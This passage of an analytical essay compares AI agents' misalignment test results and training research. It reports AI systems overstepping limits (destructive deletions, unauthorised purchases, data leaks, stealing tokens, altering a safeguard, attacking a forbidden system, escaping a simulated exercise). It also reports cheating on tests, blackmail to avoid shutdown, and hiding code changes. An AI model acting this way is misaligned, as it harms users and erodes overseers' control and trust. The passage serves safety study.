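| Workplace tests: any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Workplace tests with confirmation rules: destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Workplace tests with confirmation rules: any misaligned outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
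| Replayed staff coding tasks: flags at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Hacking test: attacks on a forbidden shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

The workplace tests cover computer and browser use in applications such as email and project management, so a 0.0% rate there is weak evidence of how a model would use `rm -rf` on a server. The other misaligned outcomes include unauthorised purchases and data leaks, which made up much of Sol's 18.8%.

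All four models that OpenAI tested, including the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, had a destructive rate of 0.0% when given rules about when to ask for the user's approval. The rules reduced this kind of damage as much as the difference in training between Sol and Astra did. They helped less with other outcomes, where Astra still did clearly better.

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Without the confirmation rules, the card's figures imply an 82% reduction from Sol, so the announcement probably used a different version of the test or different settings.

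The replayed staff tasks are closer to real use. Out of 54,218 tasks, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34, a reduction of about 53%. If the two models had the same true rate and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance far less than once in a thousand comparisons. The improvement in this simulation was therefore real, but smaller than in the invented workplaces. Mythos Preview also improved less on material taken from real sessions. In both cases, the tests being compared measured different behaviours, so the pattern is only suggestive.

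Flags for searching for credentials rose, even though the total number of flags fell. None of OpenAI's four examples of serious cases for Astra involves lost data. In one, Astra altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code, and in another it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages. The agent at PocketOS also began by finding a token it hadn't been given, so progress on preventing deletions may not reduce the steps that lead to them.

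The hacking test is better evidence of transfer. OpenAI chose extremely difficult problems and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. The company says it built no training environments to target this test, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose in other tasks. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. As the argument for variety would lead us to expect, the effect of penalties applied across many different tasks seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar opportunity to cheat.

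The caution did not carry over everywhere. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in another simulated hacking exercise, where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, for example by writing malicious code for an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra seems to respect explicit boundaries more reliably than ones it has to infer, and most servers don't come with explicit boundaries. The institute notes that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and can't yet tell how much this influenced its actions.

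None of these results isolates the effect of training environments. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra spans the entire training process, from the mix of pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. It also taught the model to apply its published principles to many realistic cases. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so it may notice hazards that Sol missed. The hazardous environments could account for most of the improvement or none of it, and finding out would require a version of Astra trained the same way but without them.

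The same environment might also affect models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values before giving them identical examples of good behaviour. The models' resulting values depended on the documents. So an environment that trains one model to protect users' data might train another only to avoid a penalty.

Reports of destruction have continued. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blamed GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, for wrecking a server set-up and causing more than $10,000 in costs. This is a single unconfirmed complaint about a different model, so it doesn't contradict Astra's scores.

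### Training close to the test, or on reasons

The closest study to a controlled comparison concerns blackmail and sabotage rather than deletion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in invented dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

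| Training material | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

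The most surprising result is in the second row, where about 10,000 examples of the right behaviour, in situations very like the test, removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Examples that also explained the behaviour worked much better. The advice conversations matched the best result with 1/28 as much text, even though they contained no tools and the user, not the model, faced the dilemma.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such held-out measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on near-copies risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often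 than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not.

These results count against the simplest argument for detail, that training should resemble the situations it prepares for as closely as possible. But they don't show that training on situations unlike the test is an advantage in itself, because the quality of the explanation mattered more than the setting. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

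Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a gap in training caused the original problem. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the model acted alone with tools, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, together with documents about Claude's values, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

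Another of their experiments used reinforcement learning in chat environments where a user makes a harmful request. The researchers left the requests unchanged but added more varied, complex background instructions and descriptions of tools, which were never useful and had no working software behind them. Models trained on a mixture that included these modified environments improved faster on the dilemmas, by a small but significant margin. The additions made the environments both more varied and more like the agent's situation in the test. Either could explain the benefit, so the experiment can't show that realism was responsible.

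Most of the other experiments trained models on written examples, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same situations in reinforcement learning. Models have improved on the blackmail tests, but in follow-up work with new simulated settings, Anthropic still found concerning behaviour, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to code.

The difference between blackmail and an accidental deletion limits what developers can learn from this. Blackmail is deliberate, as was GPT-5.6's substitution of one virtual machine for another. Giving the model reasons for caution can help in such cases, for example that the user's permission covered particular machines, that somebody may be working on the others, and that asking takes a minute. But explaining why data matters would not have corrected a mistaken belief about what `$HOME` meant. To avoid that kind of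 mistake, the agent needs to practise in an environment that behaves like real software, or learn to print a path before deleting it.

| Failure | What the agent gets wrong | Realism that seems to matter most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deletes the home folder | What the command will do | Working software, and files worth losing outside the project |
| GPT-5.6 cleans three other machines | What the user has authorised | A believable task in which the named target is missing |
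| A script follows junctions into live files | Where a link leads | Working software |
| An agent carries on after earlier careless steps | When to stop | A long, imperfect history |

A developer could therefore keep most environments simple and varied, and add detail only where a hazard depends on it. The three-machine case needs little more than a list of names and a user who can answer a question, so a generator could produce thousands of versions with servers, customer accounts or branches of code. The home-folder case needs a real shell, but once a developer has built it, changing the files and the task takes little work. Before reinforcement learning starts, the agent could train on a few thousand written examples that explain why a careful engineer checks the target, asks the user or makes a copy. The reward would then not need to cover explanations. If it did, the agent might learn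 to produce whatever reasoning a judging model scores highly.
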